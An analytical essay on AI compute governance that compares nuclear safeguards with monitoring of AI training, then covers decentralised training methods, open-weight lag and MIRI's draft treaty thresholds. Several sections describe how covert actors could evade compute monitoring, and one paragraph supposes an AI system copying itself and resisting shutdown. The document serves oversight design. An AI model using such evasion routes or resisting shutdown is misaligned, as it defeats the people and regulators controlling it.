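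Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, largely agrees. He is a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide. He counts 13 countries that managed without outside help, against Kemp's 14, and, unlike Kemp, offers an explanation for their restraint. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Jenkins thinks members see a shared benefit in keeping the treaty and do not want an arms race with their neighbours.

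He counts only nine members that did, or may have done, secret nuclear work after joining the treaty, and says that all but Iraq and Syria gave it up well short of a weapon. This is probably too optimistic. North Korea joined the treaty, left it and built weapons, which is hard to reconcile with his count, and the count can't include programmes that nobody suspects.

Other researchers think controls were more effective. According to *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation listed by OSTI, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and relied on foreign procurement. Kemp accepts that they bought abroad but disagrees about what they could have built otherwise, which the historical record can't settle. His total of 14 is weaker evidence here than it looks, because it includes rich industrial countries like Italy and Sweden. Kemp responds that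 tools that were state of the art in the 1950s are ordinary now.

Bell and colleagues (2023) cite statistical and historical research to argue that American policy has helped keep the spread of nuclear weapons slow. This only partly conflicts with Kemp, because the policy includes security commitments that give allies less reason to want their own weapons.

### How the safeguards changed

For the first two decades of the treaty's inspection system, inspectors hardly looked for hidden plants. They checked the material that a state had declared, one declared site at a time. In 1991, after the Gulf War, they found that Iraq had built a secret nuclear programme alongside its declared one.

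The IAEA started with measures that its existing powers allowed. In 1995, the agency's board endorsed unannounced inspections and environmental sampling, according to DFAT, the Australian foreign ministry. To sample a site, inspectors collect material there and test it for traces of undeclared work. They had already used the technique in Iraq after the war and then in North Korea, where the results did not match the government's account of its plutonium.

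Other measures needed new legal authority. The IAEA records that its board approved the model for an Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to accept, in May 1997. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening measures*, states that accept it must report research that involves no nuclear material and tell inspectors who makes and exports sensitive equipment. Inspectors can also collect samples outside declared sites. Before 1991, they had mainly checked whether all declared material was there, but the protocol let them investigate whether a country was hiding anything elsewhere.

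By the end of 2020 the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material in 72 countries was in peaceful use, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. But a government can withdraw its cooperation. Iran, for example, began applying the Additional Protocol in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021.

Sampling works best when inspectors already know where to go. *Screening of Potential Sites for Undeclared Nuclear Facilities* warns that searching large areas this way might require many sampling sites and "exorbitant costs". Kemp's 2016 review, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, found that nobody had deployed a robust system, partly because of cost and partly because simple countermeasures could defeat one. Inspectors therefore usually rely on intelligence agencies and informants to find the site.

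Governments also tried to persuade other states not to pursue nuclear weapons, with mixed results. Pressure worked on Taiwan and South Korea, which depended on outside protection. Libya gave up its programme in return for relief from sanctions and better relations. North Korea accepted aid and security assurances in 1994, but its weapons programme later re-emerged.

### How late the discoveries came

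The table draws on Kemp's chapter and, for Iran's public exposure and the start of Iraq's programme, on Wood and colleagues.

| Centrifuge programme | How outsiders learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Russia told the United States after the Soviet collapse | About 34 years after the first plant opened |
| China | A human source told US intelligence, which could not confirm it | In doubt for almost two decades |
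| Iraq | Iraq disclosed it to inspectors after the Gulf War | About four years |
| Libya | Intelligence agencies were watching Khan's network | About 16 years |
| Iran | Intelligence, then public exposure by non-government sources | Up to six years for intelligence; more than 15 for the public |

Non-government sources revealed Iran's enrichment programme, which included a plant at Natanz, in August 2002. In February 2003 Iran confirmed that it was building two centrifuge plants. By then it had been working on enrichment in secret for more than 15 years. Kemp infers from newspaper reports that somebody had detected the programme before January 1991, so foreign governments may have known of it for a decade before the public did.

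Inspectors who went to Natanz in the months after the exposure learned of enrichment experiments that Iran should have reported. They also found traces of highly enriched uranium, which suggested that some of the equipment had come from abroad. Investigators eventually identified Khan's network as the supplier. Sampling at the site helped establish what Iran had done and where it had bought its machines, but inspectors first needed someone to point them to it.

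Iran hid its enrichment work for fifteen years, but its plants were still under construction when they were exposed, so monitoring had not failed completely. Iran did not test its first full set of linked centrifuges until April 2006, more than three and a half years later, partly because it suspended enrichment during negotiations. Other governments had time to respond before the plants could produce much, although the talks failed. They might have less time if a centrifuge plant were already finished. Wood and colleagues warn that its owner could switch it from reactor fuel to weapons material before anyone could organise a political response.

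### How far the comparison goes

Monitors of uranium enrichment and of AI training both start by looking for large buildings that use a lot of power, and both detect less as the smallest useful facility shrinks. The nuclear regime outlasted its first method of detection because inspectors found other signals and because few states wanted to cheat. The second reason probably mattered more, since the new signals often came late and many states that could have built weapons chose not to.

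Nuclear inspectors also had much more time to adapt. The smallest useful plant shrank mainly in one step, when centrifuges replaced diffusion. The Additional Protocol came 37 years after McCone's warning. If that step cut the power needed from 400 megawatts to 4, it was a 100-fold reduction. Algorithmic progress would cut the compute needed to train a given AI system by the same factor in just over four years at the lowest central estimate (a factor of 3 a year), and in a little over one year at the highest (a factor of 60 a year).

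Every enrichment plant, however small, needs uranium. Governments can monitor the uranium trade, and inspectors can find the particles that handling uranium leaves behind. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but a chip carries little or no lasting trace of what it has calculated, so inspectors may have nothing to sample after a secret training run.

Theft is also more serious in AI. After Khan stole the designs, Pakistan still had to build a plant and enrich uranium, and enriched uranium cannot be copied. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and can copy it.

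The incentives to cheat also differ. A country without an enrichment plant can buy reactor fuel abroad, often for less than making it would cost, so most members of the nuclear treaty lose little economically by not enriching uranium. A company or country that agreed not to train more capable AI systems would give up something it could use and sell. Unless supervised developers could supply a substitute, far more parties would have a reason to cheat than under the nuclear treaty.

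## Training across scattered sites and running released models

Centrifuges made uranium enrichment harder to detect by shrinking the plant. An AI project might escape notice at full size by dividing one large training run among many small sites. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, running it takes only a few chips. A regime that monitors large data centres could miss both activities.

### Why training normally needs one site

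A single set of chips would take far too long to process a leading model's training data, so developers train several copies of the model at once, each on a different share of the data. This method is called data parallelism. After each batch of text, every copy calculates how its parameters should change. The copies then average their results, apply the same change and start on the next batch. The chips exchange these updates several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article from the news outlet Transformer.

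Because the copies move in step, one slow or broken chip holds up all the others. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 405B. The copies also have to exchange a lot of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Over a typical home connection, with an upload speed of about 60 megabits a second, each update would take eight days and the whole training run about 5,000 years. Inside a data centre, special cables and switches carry the same traffic fast enough to keep the chips busy.

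### What low-communication methods change

Researchers have found that the copies can manage with far fewer exchanges. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. Every site starts a round with the same parameters, θ, and trains alone for a fixed number of steps on its own data. Site i finishes with slightly different parameters, θ_i. With n sites, the average change is

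Δ = (1/n) × [(θ − θ_1) + (θ − θ_2) + … + (θ − θ_n)]

DiLoCo uses Δ as a direction for updating θ and adds momentum from earlier rounds. This gives a much better model than subtracting Δ from θ, which would only average the sites' models. All the sites then begin the next round from the new θ.

Douillard and colleagues found that sites could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. In the DeepSeek example, that would reduce 5,000 years of communication to about ten. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 32 would cut that to just over a year. Later versions send the model in pieces while training continues, so the sites spend less time waiting.

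The method becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight hurt training as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued to 10,000 sites, far more than anyone has tested, a developer would need about six times as much compute as in a single data centre. In the lifetime formula, that penalty would make the largest hidden run (M) six times smaller. The regime would then last 1.6 years longer if its safety margin shrinks threefold a year, and about five months longer if it shrinks 60-fold a year.

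The stage of training that produces reasoning models suits scattered sites particularly well. Developers have the model write many attempts at a problem, then score the attempts automatically and adjust the model's parameters to favour the better ones. Much of the computing goes into writing the attempts, which a site can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model.

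### The largest public runs

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of training run that policy debates often confuse. It calls a run "distributed" if one organisation coordinates it across distant sites, and "decentralised" if a community supplies the chips and nobody is in charge.

Large companies distribute training because they struggle to get enough electricity in one place. The biggest runs already needed well over 100 megawatts when Kryś and colleagues wrote, and forecasts for 2030 reached five gigawatts or more. By then, Google had trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, and OpenAI had done the same with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a ten-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. Each site would still be very large, so inspectors could find it.

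The decentralised runs are much smaller, but they matter more for monitoring because their sites can be small too. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run that its developers had found by March 2026, which was their own. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join without permission, and a blockchain system rewarded participants for useful work. In each round, sites trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates over ordinary internet links. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, with an average of about 17 per round.

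The table compares this run with two earlier runs and with Google's test of a newer method, Decoupled DiLoCo. The compute figures use the standard approximation of six FLOP per parameter per training token (a word or piece of a word).

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Separate groups of chips | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 | 82% |
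| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | – | – |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | Up to 20 | 94.5% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo test (2026) | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | 8 | 88%, with simulated breakdowns |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in the usual way on almost twice as much text. It did worse on some other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B benefited from almost three years of improvements in data and methods, and Lidin and colleagues accept that the comparison is not controlled. The result still shows that a scattered run can produce a working model of this size.

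*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes Google's method for continuing to train when equipment fails. Earlier versions of DiLoCo made every site finish a round before any could go on. In the new version, a central coordinator waits for a minimum number of sites, which can be just one, gives the others a short grace period and then carries on. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. Google simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so a chip failed about every half minute. Divided into eight independent groups, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful training, compared with 58% under the standard method, and the finished models did about equally well on tests. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of two to five gigabits a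 second.

Google has ordinary commercial reasons for this work, because the method copes with faulty hardware and lets a company combine old and new chips in one run. A ban on research into distributed training would therefore do law-abiding companies some harm. Until governments impose one, the published methods will probably keep improving.

### How far behind the frontier these runs are

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the compute behind leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within Epoch AI's compute range for those runs and used about a twentieth of the European Union's compute threshold. The network that trained it ran at roughly one three-hundredth of the speed of a leading data centre.

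Since 2020, the compute used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will do so this decade, more because of limits on money and chips than because of the methods. It uses Folding@home, a project that simulated proteins on donated computers, to gauge how much computing power volunteers can assemble. At its peak speed, that network could have done a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold, in 100 days. Kryś and colleagues warn that protein simulation and AI training are different kinds of work, so the real figure would probably be lower.

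If an agreement froze the frontier, decentralised networks could catch up with it. Growing 20-fold a year, they would close a thousandfold gap in about 2.3 years. They would have trouble growing that fast under an agreement, though, because a network that recruits strangers has to advertise, and the police can read the advertisements. A state or a rich company that wanted to cheat would more likely buy its own chips.

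Robi Rahman of MIRI simulated training on groups of chips too small for regulators to track, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers. He estimated that under $4 billion of hardware could exceed 10^26 FLOP, the highest threshold in any current regulation. He considers that price unappealing but not prohibitive. The true cost could be much higher, because the simulation extrapolates from published experiments and 10^26 FLOP is about 200 times what Covenant-72B used.

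### What governments could do about it, and at what cost

MIRI's most developed response is a limit on memory. In the methods above, each site normally holds a full copy of the model, so a site with little memory can't contribute much to training a large one. MIRI's draft international agreement originally required registration for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) extends this to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret training run and forces the cheat to use five times as many sites. It also requires owners of high-memory clusters to register them, whatever they use them for.

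Governments could also lower the size limit, but Barnett notes that tracking then becomes harder and more intrusive. A limit of a few chips would cover university departments and small firms. He also suggests asking internet providers to look for unusual patterns of data transfer, though he thinks competent adversaries might defeat this. Such monitoring would mean inspecting the traffic of many innocent customers.

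Cloud companies could check who their customers are and what they are running. This works less well when a customer divides a job among several companies, because no single company sees all of it. Ansari reports that software for recognising AI training is also less accurate then. The companies would have to share information about their customers, and Kryś and colleagues think progress on such schemes is too slow. They suggest that export controls might focus more on memory speed and the networking equipment inside servers.

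That leaves intelligence agencies, inspections at short notice and informants. MIRI thinks these would very probably expose a secret network, because technicians would have to visit each of its tens of thousands of sites. The argument is persuasive at that scale, but if algorithms improve tenfold a year, a project that needs 20,000 sites today would need only 200 in two years. A state could fit 200 small sites into military bases and staff them with people it trusts. Iran's enrichment programme, with far fewer sites to hide, stayed secret from the public for more than 15 years.

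Even an open network might be hard to stop. In a fully decentralised one, the machines coordinate among themselves and the rest continue if some drop out, so there is no operator whom a court could order to shut it down. Kryś and colleagues say nobody had built such a network for training when they wrote, though several start-ups wanted to. They add that a ban would sacrifice benefits. For example, hospitals or companies could help train a model without handing over private data, and collectively owned models could limit the power of a few large firms.

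### Running a finished model

All these measures try to catch a model before its training is finished. Running a finished model takes much less compute than training it. For every token in the training text, the chips make one forward pass through the model to predict it, then do about twice that much work to correct the parameters. Generating a token with the finished model takes only the forward pass. Training Covenant-72B on 1.1 trillion tokens therefore took about as much compute as generating 3.3 trillion. A single copy writing ten tokens a second would take about 10,000 years to use that much.

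A machine needs enough memory to hold a model's weights in order to run it. MIRI's proposed memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes would make secret training more expensive, but it would still allow people to run the largest downloadable models, whose weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes.

Barnett would therefore stop dangerous models at the training stage, because governments would otherwise have to control even very small clusters. A model that can automate AI research is especially troublesome, because people could use it to find more efficient training methods without a large training run of their own. The compute needed to train the next dangerous model would then fall faster.

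A government that deletes the model cannot prove to others that it has destroyed every copy. Barnett doubts that even tamper-proof records of the whole training process would prove this, since someone might have extracted the weights from the hardware. The developer's own staff could do this much more easily than an outside thief. Barnett thinks the minimum response is to monitor everything the developer runs and keep watching for stolen weights, and even that may come too late if someone has already taken a copy off-site.

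Monitors could check inference either by looking for forbidden uses, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or by confirming that chips run only approved models. Researchers have made some progress on the second. Auditors can repeat a calculation and compare the answers, but AI chips often give slightly different results each time, and a cheat could hide information in the differences. According to MIRI, Naci Cankaya found that most of this apparent randomness comes from how a developer arranges its hardware and software. An auditor who has a record of that arrangement can reproduce the output exactly, even on a different kind of chip. This would help at a data centre that has agreed to inspection, but not with an undeclared cluster.

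If a developer has shared a model's weights with only a few partners, authorities might still stop the weights from spreading further. Barnett thinks that after public release, it could become effectively impossible to keep people from running the model. A system that could copy itself to new computers and resist being shut down would be worse still. He cites a RAND study of last resorts against such a system, including shutting down the global internet and setting off high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground, but he is not confident that even these would work.

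### How soon downloadable models catch up

People who want to misuse a model don't need to train or steal one if a company has released a similar open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Neither figure measures the lag for biological weapons or automated AI research, which could be longer or shorter.

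A regime that monitors training but permits it fails if open-weight models soon match the supervised ones. Suppose a supervised company trains the first model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and open-weight developers match it four months later. Anyone with a small cluster can then run an equivalent model without doing any training for the monitors to record. In the earlier example of a company, an institute and a criminal group, the government had four years before the group could afford to train such a model. If the group can download one instead, the government has only four months to test the first model, agree on what it can do and prepare a defence.

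The lag does less damage to a regime that caps training everywhere. Companies that release open-weight models also train them on large clusters. Alibaba's training run for Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, came close to the European threshold. A cap that also applied to these companies, and stayed below the dangerous level, would prevent them from publishing a dangerous model. The lag does more damage if an agreement leaves out a country whose companies publish their weights, or if it lets some developers train more capable models than others can safely be allowed to train. Open-weight companies might also stop publishing, in which case Kryś and colleagues expect decentralised training to become a more important source of unrestricted models.

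### What still needs a lot of compute

Kryś and colleagues argue that releasing a model does not spread its capabilities on a large scale, because running many copies takes specialised chips that usually sit in large clusters and cost more than most people can afford.

Suppose eight chips can run 20 copies of a model at once. An attacker who wants help with a single weapon needs one such machine, perhaps for a few days. Someone who wants 10,000 AI workers, to carry out research or attack thousands of computer networks at once, needs 4,000 chips, drawing around five megawatts. Monitors may therefore be able to detect uses that need many copies for years after they can no longer detect uses that need only one machine. Barnett makes a similar point about models that become more capable when they run longer on each problem. If reaching a dangerous level that way takes enough compute, it may be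 possible only on large clusters that are already under supervision.

Those 4,000 chips do not have to be in one building. AI workers can do separate jobs without constantly exchanging updates, so they are easier to scatter than a training run. In INTELLECT-2, hundreds of machines have already generated text for a common project. Whether monitors notice a large hidden workforce would then depend mostly on how many chips are missing from the register, and more efficient models would need fewer chips per worker. Even a few hundred copies might be enough to do harm if they did AI research, because one good idea about training would lower the cost of training for everyone who learned of it.

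## The MIRI draft agreement: low thresholds and limits on research

If the compute needed to train a dangerous system keeps falling, governments could lower the legal limit on training compute at the same pace. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed this in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME magazine in March 2023. He called on governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips, cap the compute anyone may use for training, and lower the cap over the years as training methods became more efficient.

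A ceiling that starts at C FLOP must fall to C/g^t after t years to hold the permitted level of ability constant. Here g is again the yearly factor of algorithmic progress. If g is 3, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP falls to about 1.7 × 10^19 in ten years, which one H100 can perform in less than a day. If g is 16, it falls that far in about four years. By then regulators would have to police single chips, and next they would have to police home computers. They would also need to know g to set the ceiling correctly, and published estimates of it differ twentyfold.

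In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a complete draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that caps training at a low level and bans research that makes training more efficient. The research ban is meant to avoid having to lower the cap later. The agreement aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues think that might take decades.

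### The four limits and the reasons for them

| What the draft limits | Level | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Training without oversight | 10^22 FLOP | The developer must declare the run and wait for approval |
| Further training of existing models | 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Any training run | 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Chips in one unmonitored cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must keep the chips at a declared, monitored site |

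Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI systems can do, and they use compute only as a proxy. A companion post, MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, says that "nobody knows" how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other system with a dangerous ability. Researchers can estimate from a model's compute how well it will predict text, but they struggle to infer from that what it will be able to do. Their estimates also assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

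MIRI calls its ban on training above 10^24 FLOP a gamble. It is betting that nobody could train a superintelligence with that much compute, using the methods and data available when the agreement starts. To be cautious, it set the limit below the compute used to train near-frontier models of 2025 such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP). A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. The limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold, which only triggers extra duties.

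The threshold also has to allow for progress before the agreement takes effect, and MIRI guessed that putting it into effect would take one or two years. If methods improve threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP after two years would achieve what took 9 × 10^24 FLOP with the old methods. At 16-fold a year, Scher's median estimate for catch-up progress, it would match an old run of about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is roughly half the compute used for the largest models of 2025, so most of the safety margin could be gone by the time the agreement began.

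Oversight would start at 10^22 FLOP, which would leave hobbyists alone because nobody is likely to use that much compute by accident. Models trained with about this much compute have so far seemed harmless. MIRI is also betting that methods developed illegally after the agreement starts would not be good enough to produce a superintelligence with 10^22 FLOP.

The hundredfold gap between the two thresholds gives that bet some margin for error. Until illegal research has improved efficiency by a factor of 100, a run of 10^22 FLOP should achieve no more than a run of 10^24 could with the old methods. If efficiency continued to improve by a factor of 3 a year, the gap would last just over four years. For it to last 20 years, improvement would have to stay below about 26% a year.

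**The limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training** covers models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The draft lets people keep using these models, because a ban would be unenforceable, but it forbids large-scale retraining that could make them much more capable.

**The limit of 16 H100-equivalents** is a compromise between safety and practicality. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Scher and colleagues still chose that limit because a larger unmonitored cluster could reach the banned level of training too quickly. Sixteen H100s cost about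 $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

The draft measures a cluster by its speed, so an owner would be allowed fewer than 16 chips of a newer, faster type. In the lifetime formula, this keeps better chips from raising h (the yearly growth of the largest hidden run), at least among people who obey the rule. It doesn't stop cheats from collecting more hardware.

The draft keeps Yudkowsky's falling compute ceiling as a fallback. A technical body would test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to see whether the same compute was producing more capable systems than before. If delay posed a security risk, the body's director could lower the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it by consensus. The council's initial members would be the United States and China, so either government could stop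 the ceiling from falling.

### What 730 days of training would buy

MIRI estimates that someone with 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The estimate assumes that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, which gives each one a peak speed of about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP a second, and that half of this speed goes into useful work. The cluster's speed is then

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

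At this speed, the cluster would take 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 730 days, to reach 10^24 FLOP. It would reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for oversight, in 7.3 days, so it could pass that threshold without anyone noticing.

Scher and colleagues call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. Sastry and colleagues use 30% of peak speed. At that rate, and with 16-bit numbers, which halve the peak, 16 chips would need more than six and a half years. It makes sense to assume the faster speed when setting a safety limit.

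The calculation leaves out improvements in training methods. The table shows how long 16 H100s would take to match a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train when the agreement starts. In each case, the cheater starts training some time later and uses the best methods available by then.

| Algorithmic progress per year (g) | Starts at once | Starts after 1 year | Starts after 2 years | Starts after 3 years |
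|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 730 days | 730 days | 730 days | 730 days |
| 3 | 730 days | 243 days | 81 days | 27 days |
| 10 | 730 days | 73 days | 7 days | 18 hours |
| 16 | 730 days | 46 days | 3 days | 4 hours |
| 60 | 730 days | 12 days | 5 hours | 5 minutes |

A cheat could also use the full 730 days to train a more capable model. If training efficiency tripled each year and the cheat started after two years, 16 chips could achieve what would have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the original efficiency, more than twice the compute of DeepSeek-R1.

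MIRI hopes somebody would notice a 730-day run because it would be unprecedentedly long, but a patient cheat would train for less time. If the cheat has a fixed deadline and cannot change methods during a run, the best plan is to wait and then train for the last 1/ln(g) years. When g is 3 and the deadline is two years away, the cheat would wait 13 months and train for 11, which gives about 50% more effective compute than training for the full two years. When g is 10, the cheat would train for only the last five months and get about eight times as much effective compute as from training for the full two years.

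The limit of 16 chips therefore holds for long only if g stays close to 1.

### Whether a low compute cap would slow research

Scher and colleagues give three reasons why a cap on compute needs a limit on research as well. The first is steady progress. Citing the threefold yearly figure, they warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They think monitoring those computers might be impossible and would be morally undesirable in any case.

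Progress also sometimes jumps. The paper cites an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of progress at once. A similar jump could come with little warning. Finally, researchers might find an entirely different way of building AI that needs far less compute.

Alibaba's older Qwen model took far more compute to train than the proposed ban would allow, but the newer Qwen model that outperformed it took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the ban's threshold.

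A strict cap might still slow research indirectly, as Gundlach and colleagues suggested. Barnett (2025) examined how much it would do so in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including innovations inherited from earlier versions.

For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train every model in the original paper's experiments. Where he could, he also recorded the combined speed of the chips. For example, the original Transformer experiments ran on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips and took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. A single H100 could do that much work in about 11 hours at the speed the draft agreement assumes.

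Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute. Most of these were faster ways to do the same calculation, so the researchers could show that they worked without training a whole model. They still needed access to many chips for short tests.

Barnett then counted how many innovations various caps would have excluded. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have excluded only about half of them. Limiting researchers to the speed of eight H100s would also have excluded about half of the innovations for which the hardware used is known.

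The draft agreement's limits are looser than that. All 36 innovations in Barnett's table took less than 10^24 FLOP, and 24 took less than 10^22, the level at which oversight begins. Of the 23 with a known hardware figure, 15 used no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s. Nearly all the other eight were methods for splitting a model across many chips, which would matter less to someone with a small hidden cluster.

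The Transformer is among the innovations that took little compute to develop, and by 2023 it had saved far more compute than any other change that Gundlach and colleagues measured. The second-largest saving came from a better balance between model size and training data. In Barnett's table, the experiments behind that change took over 2,000 times as much compute as those behind the Transformer.

Caps may become more effective as experiments grow. Among innovations that required more than negligible compute, the total compute used per innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used rose about 2.1-fold. If these trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would require about 10^24 FLOP and around 1,000 H100s. A researcher limited to 16 chips could not easily repeat that work.

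Barnett's method has several limits:

- He counted only the experiments that researchers published. Failed attempts would raise the total, perhaps by a lot. On the other hand, the researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to economise, so someone working under a cap might have managed with less.
- He counted the first paper on each innovation, and left out earlier work that it built on and later tests at larger scale.
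- He left out post-training, including the methods used to make reasoning models, and any innovations that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept private.
- Every innovation counts equally, however much compute it saved.
- Some papers did not report their hardware, and developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek itself developed five of the 17 innovations he listed for DeepSeek-V3.

The lack of larger-scale tests is probably the most serious problem, because a cap could leave researchers with many promising ideas and no way to tell which work in large models. Barnett also warns that scarce compute could push researchers towards methods that take little compute to develop and suit small systems. Such methods would be especially useful to a covert project.

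He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would need to combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions. The data support this fairly well for the past, but less well for a future with much larger experiments.

### What the research ban covers and how to check it

The draft restricts four kinds of research: better methods for training general-purpose AI, training methods that would work outside monitored sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make them. A technical body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

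The draft's definition of training methods includes selecting and generating training data, which matters because better data may account for much of the recent fall in required compute. The definition excludes prompting, or finding better instructions for a finished model. The technical body would watch for improvements from prompting when it tested models.

For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the technical body would keep a list of approved methods. Before such a run, a developer would have to hand over all its training code, give inspectors access to the data and estimate the total compute. Inspectors from the United States and China would be on site, and both would have to approve the run in writing. Any unlisted method they found could be evidence of illegal research. A developer that kept the run below 10^22 FLOP, or hid it, would avoid this check.

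Inspectors would therefore also need to check on the researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI. They added up the contributors named in papers and announcements for six leading models and got 2,708. Allowing for companies that do not publish such lists, they estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work.

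Larger groups would be much harder to monitor. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The smaller numbers are reassuring only if a hidden project needs people already near the frontier. Some of the 36 innovations in Barnett's study came from small academic groups.

American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, and the researcher's own government could send someone to attend. They would also track where these people worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum.

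The International Science and Technology Center is a precedent for watching where scientists work. The United States and other governments set it up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, so that they would have less reason to sell their skills. An AI agreement would also put many specialists out of work, and paying them might be as important as interviewing them.

MIRI's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers these checks in more detail and lists 28 possible mechanisms, including search warrants and reviews of training code. It describes this as early work, and some of the mechanisms are not ready to use. Methods for verifying research are thus even less developed than those for verifying chips.

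### Objections to the draft

The draft agreement's limit of 16 H100s may be too low. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and did not cause a catastrophe. At the speed MIRI assumes, 16 H100s would need about 1,000 years to do that much computation. A critic could assume that a tenfold improvement in methods cuts this to 100 years. Requiring a small cluster to take at least 50 years to catch up would then give a limit of about 32 H100s.

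MIRI replies that the dangerous level is unknown and might be close to existing models, so it wants to keep new models well below existing ones. The critic's calculation also allows for only a tenfold improvement over half a century, which would take about two years at threefold yearly progress. The objection is therefore strongest if the research ban works almost perfectly, because if the ban works badly, even 16 chips will soon be too many.

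The research ban is hard to define. An earlier version, Article VIII on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covered all research into approaches to AI beyond machine learning, and any improvement in the methods used to create frontier models that made AI more capable or efficient. The November 2025 version applies only to work that would "materially advance" progress towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

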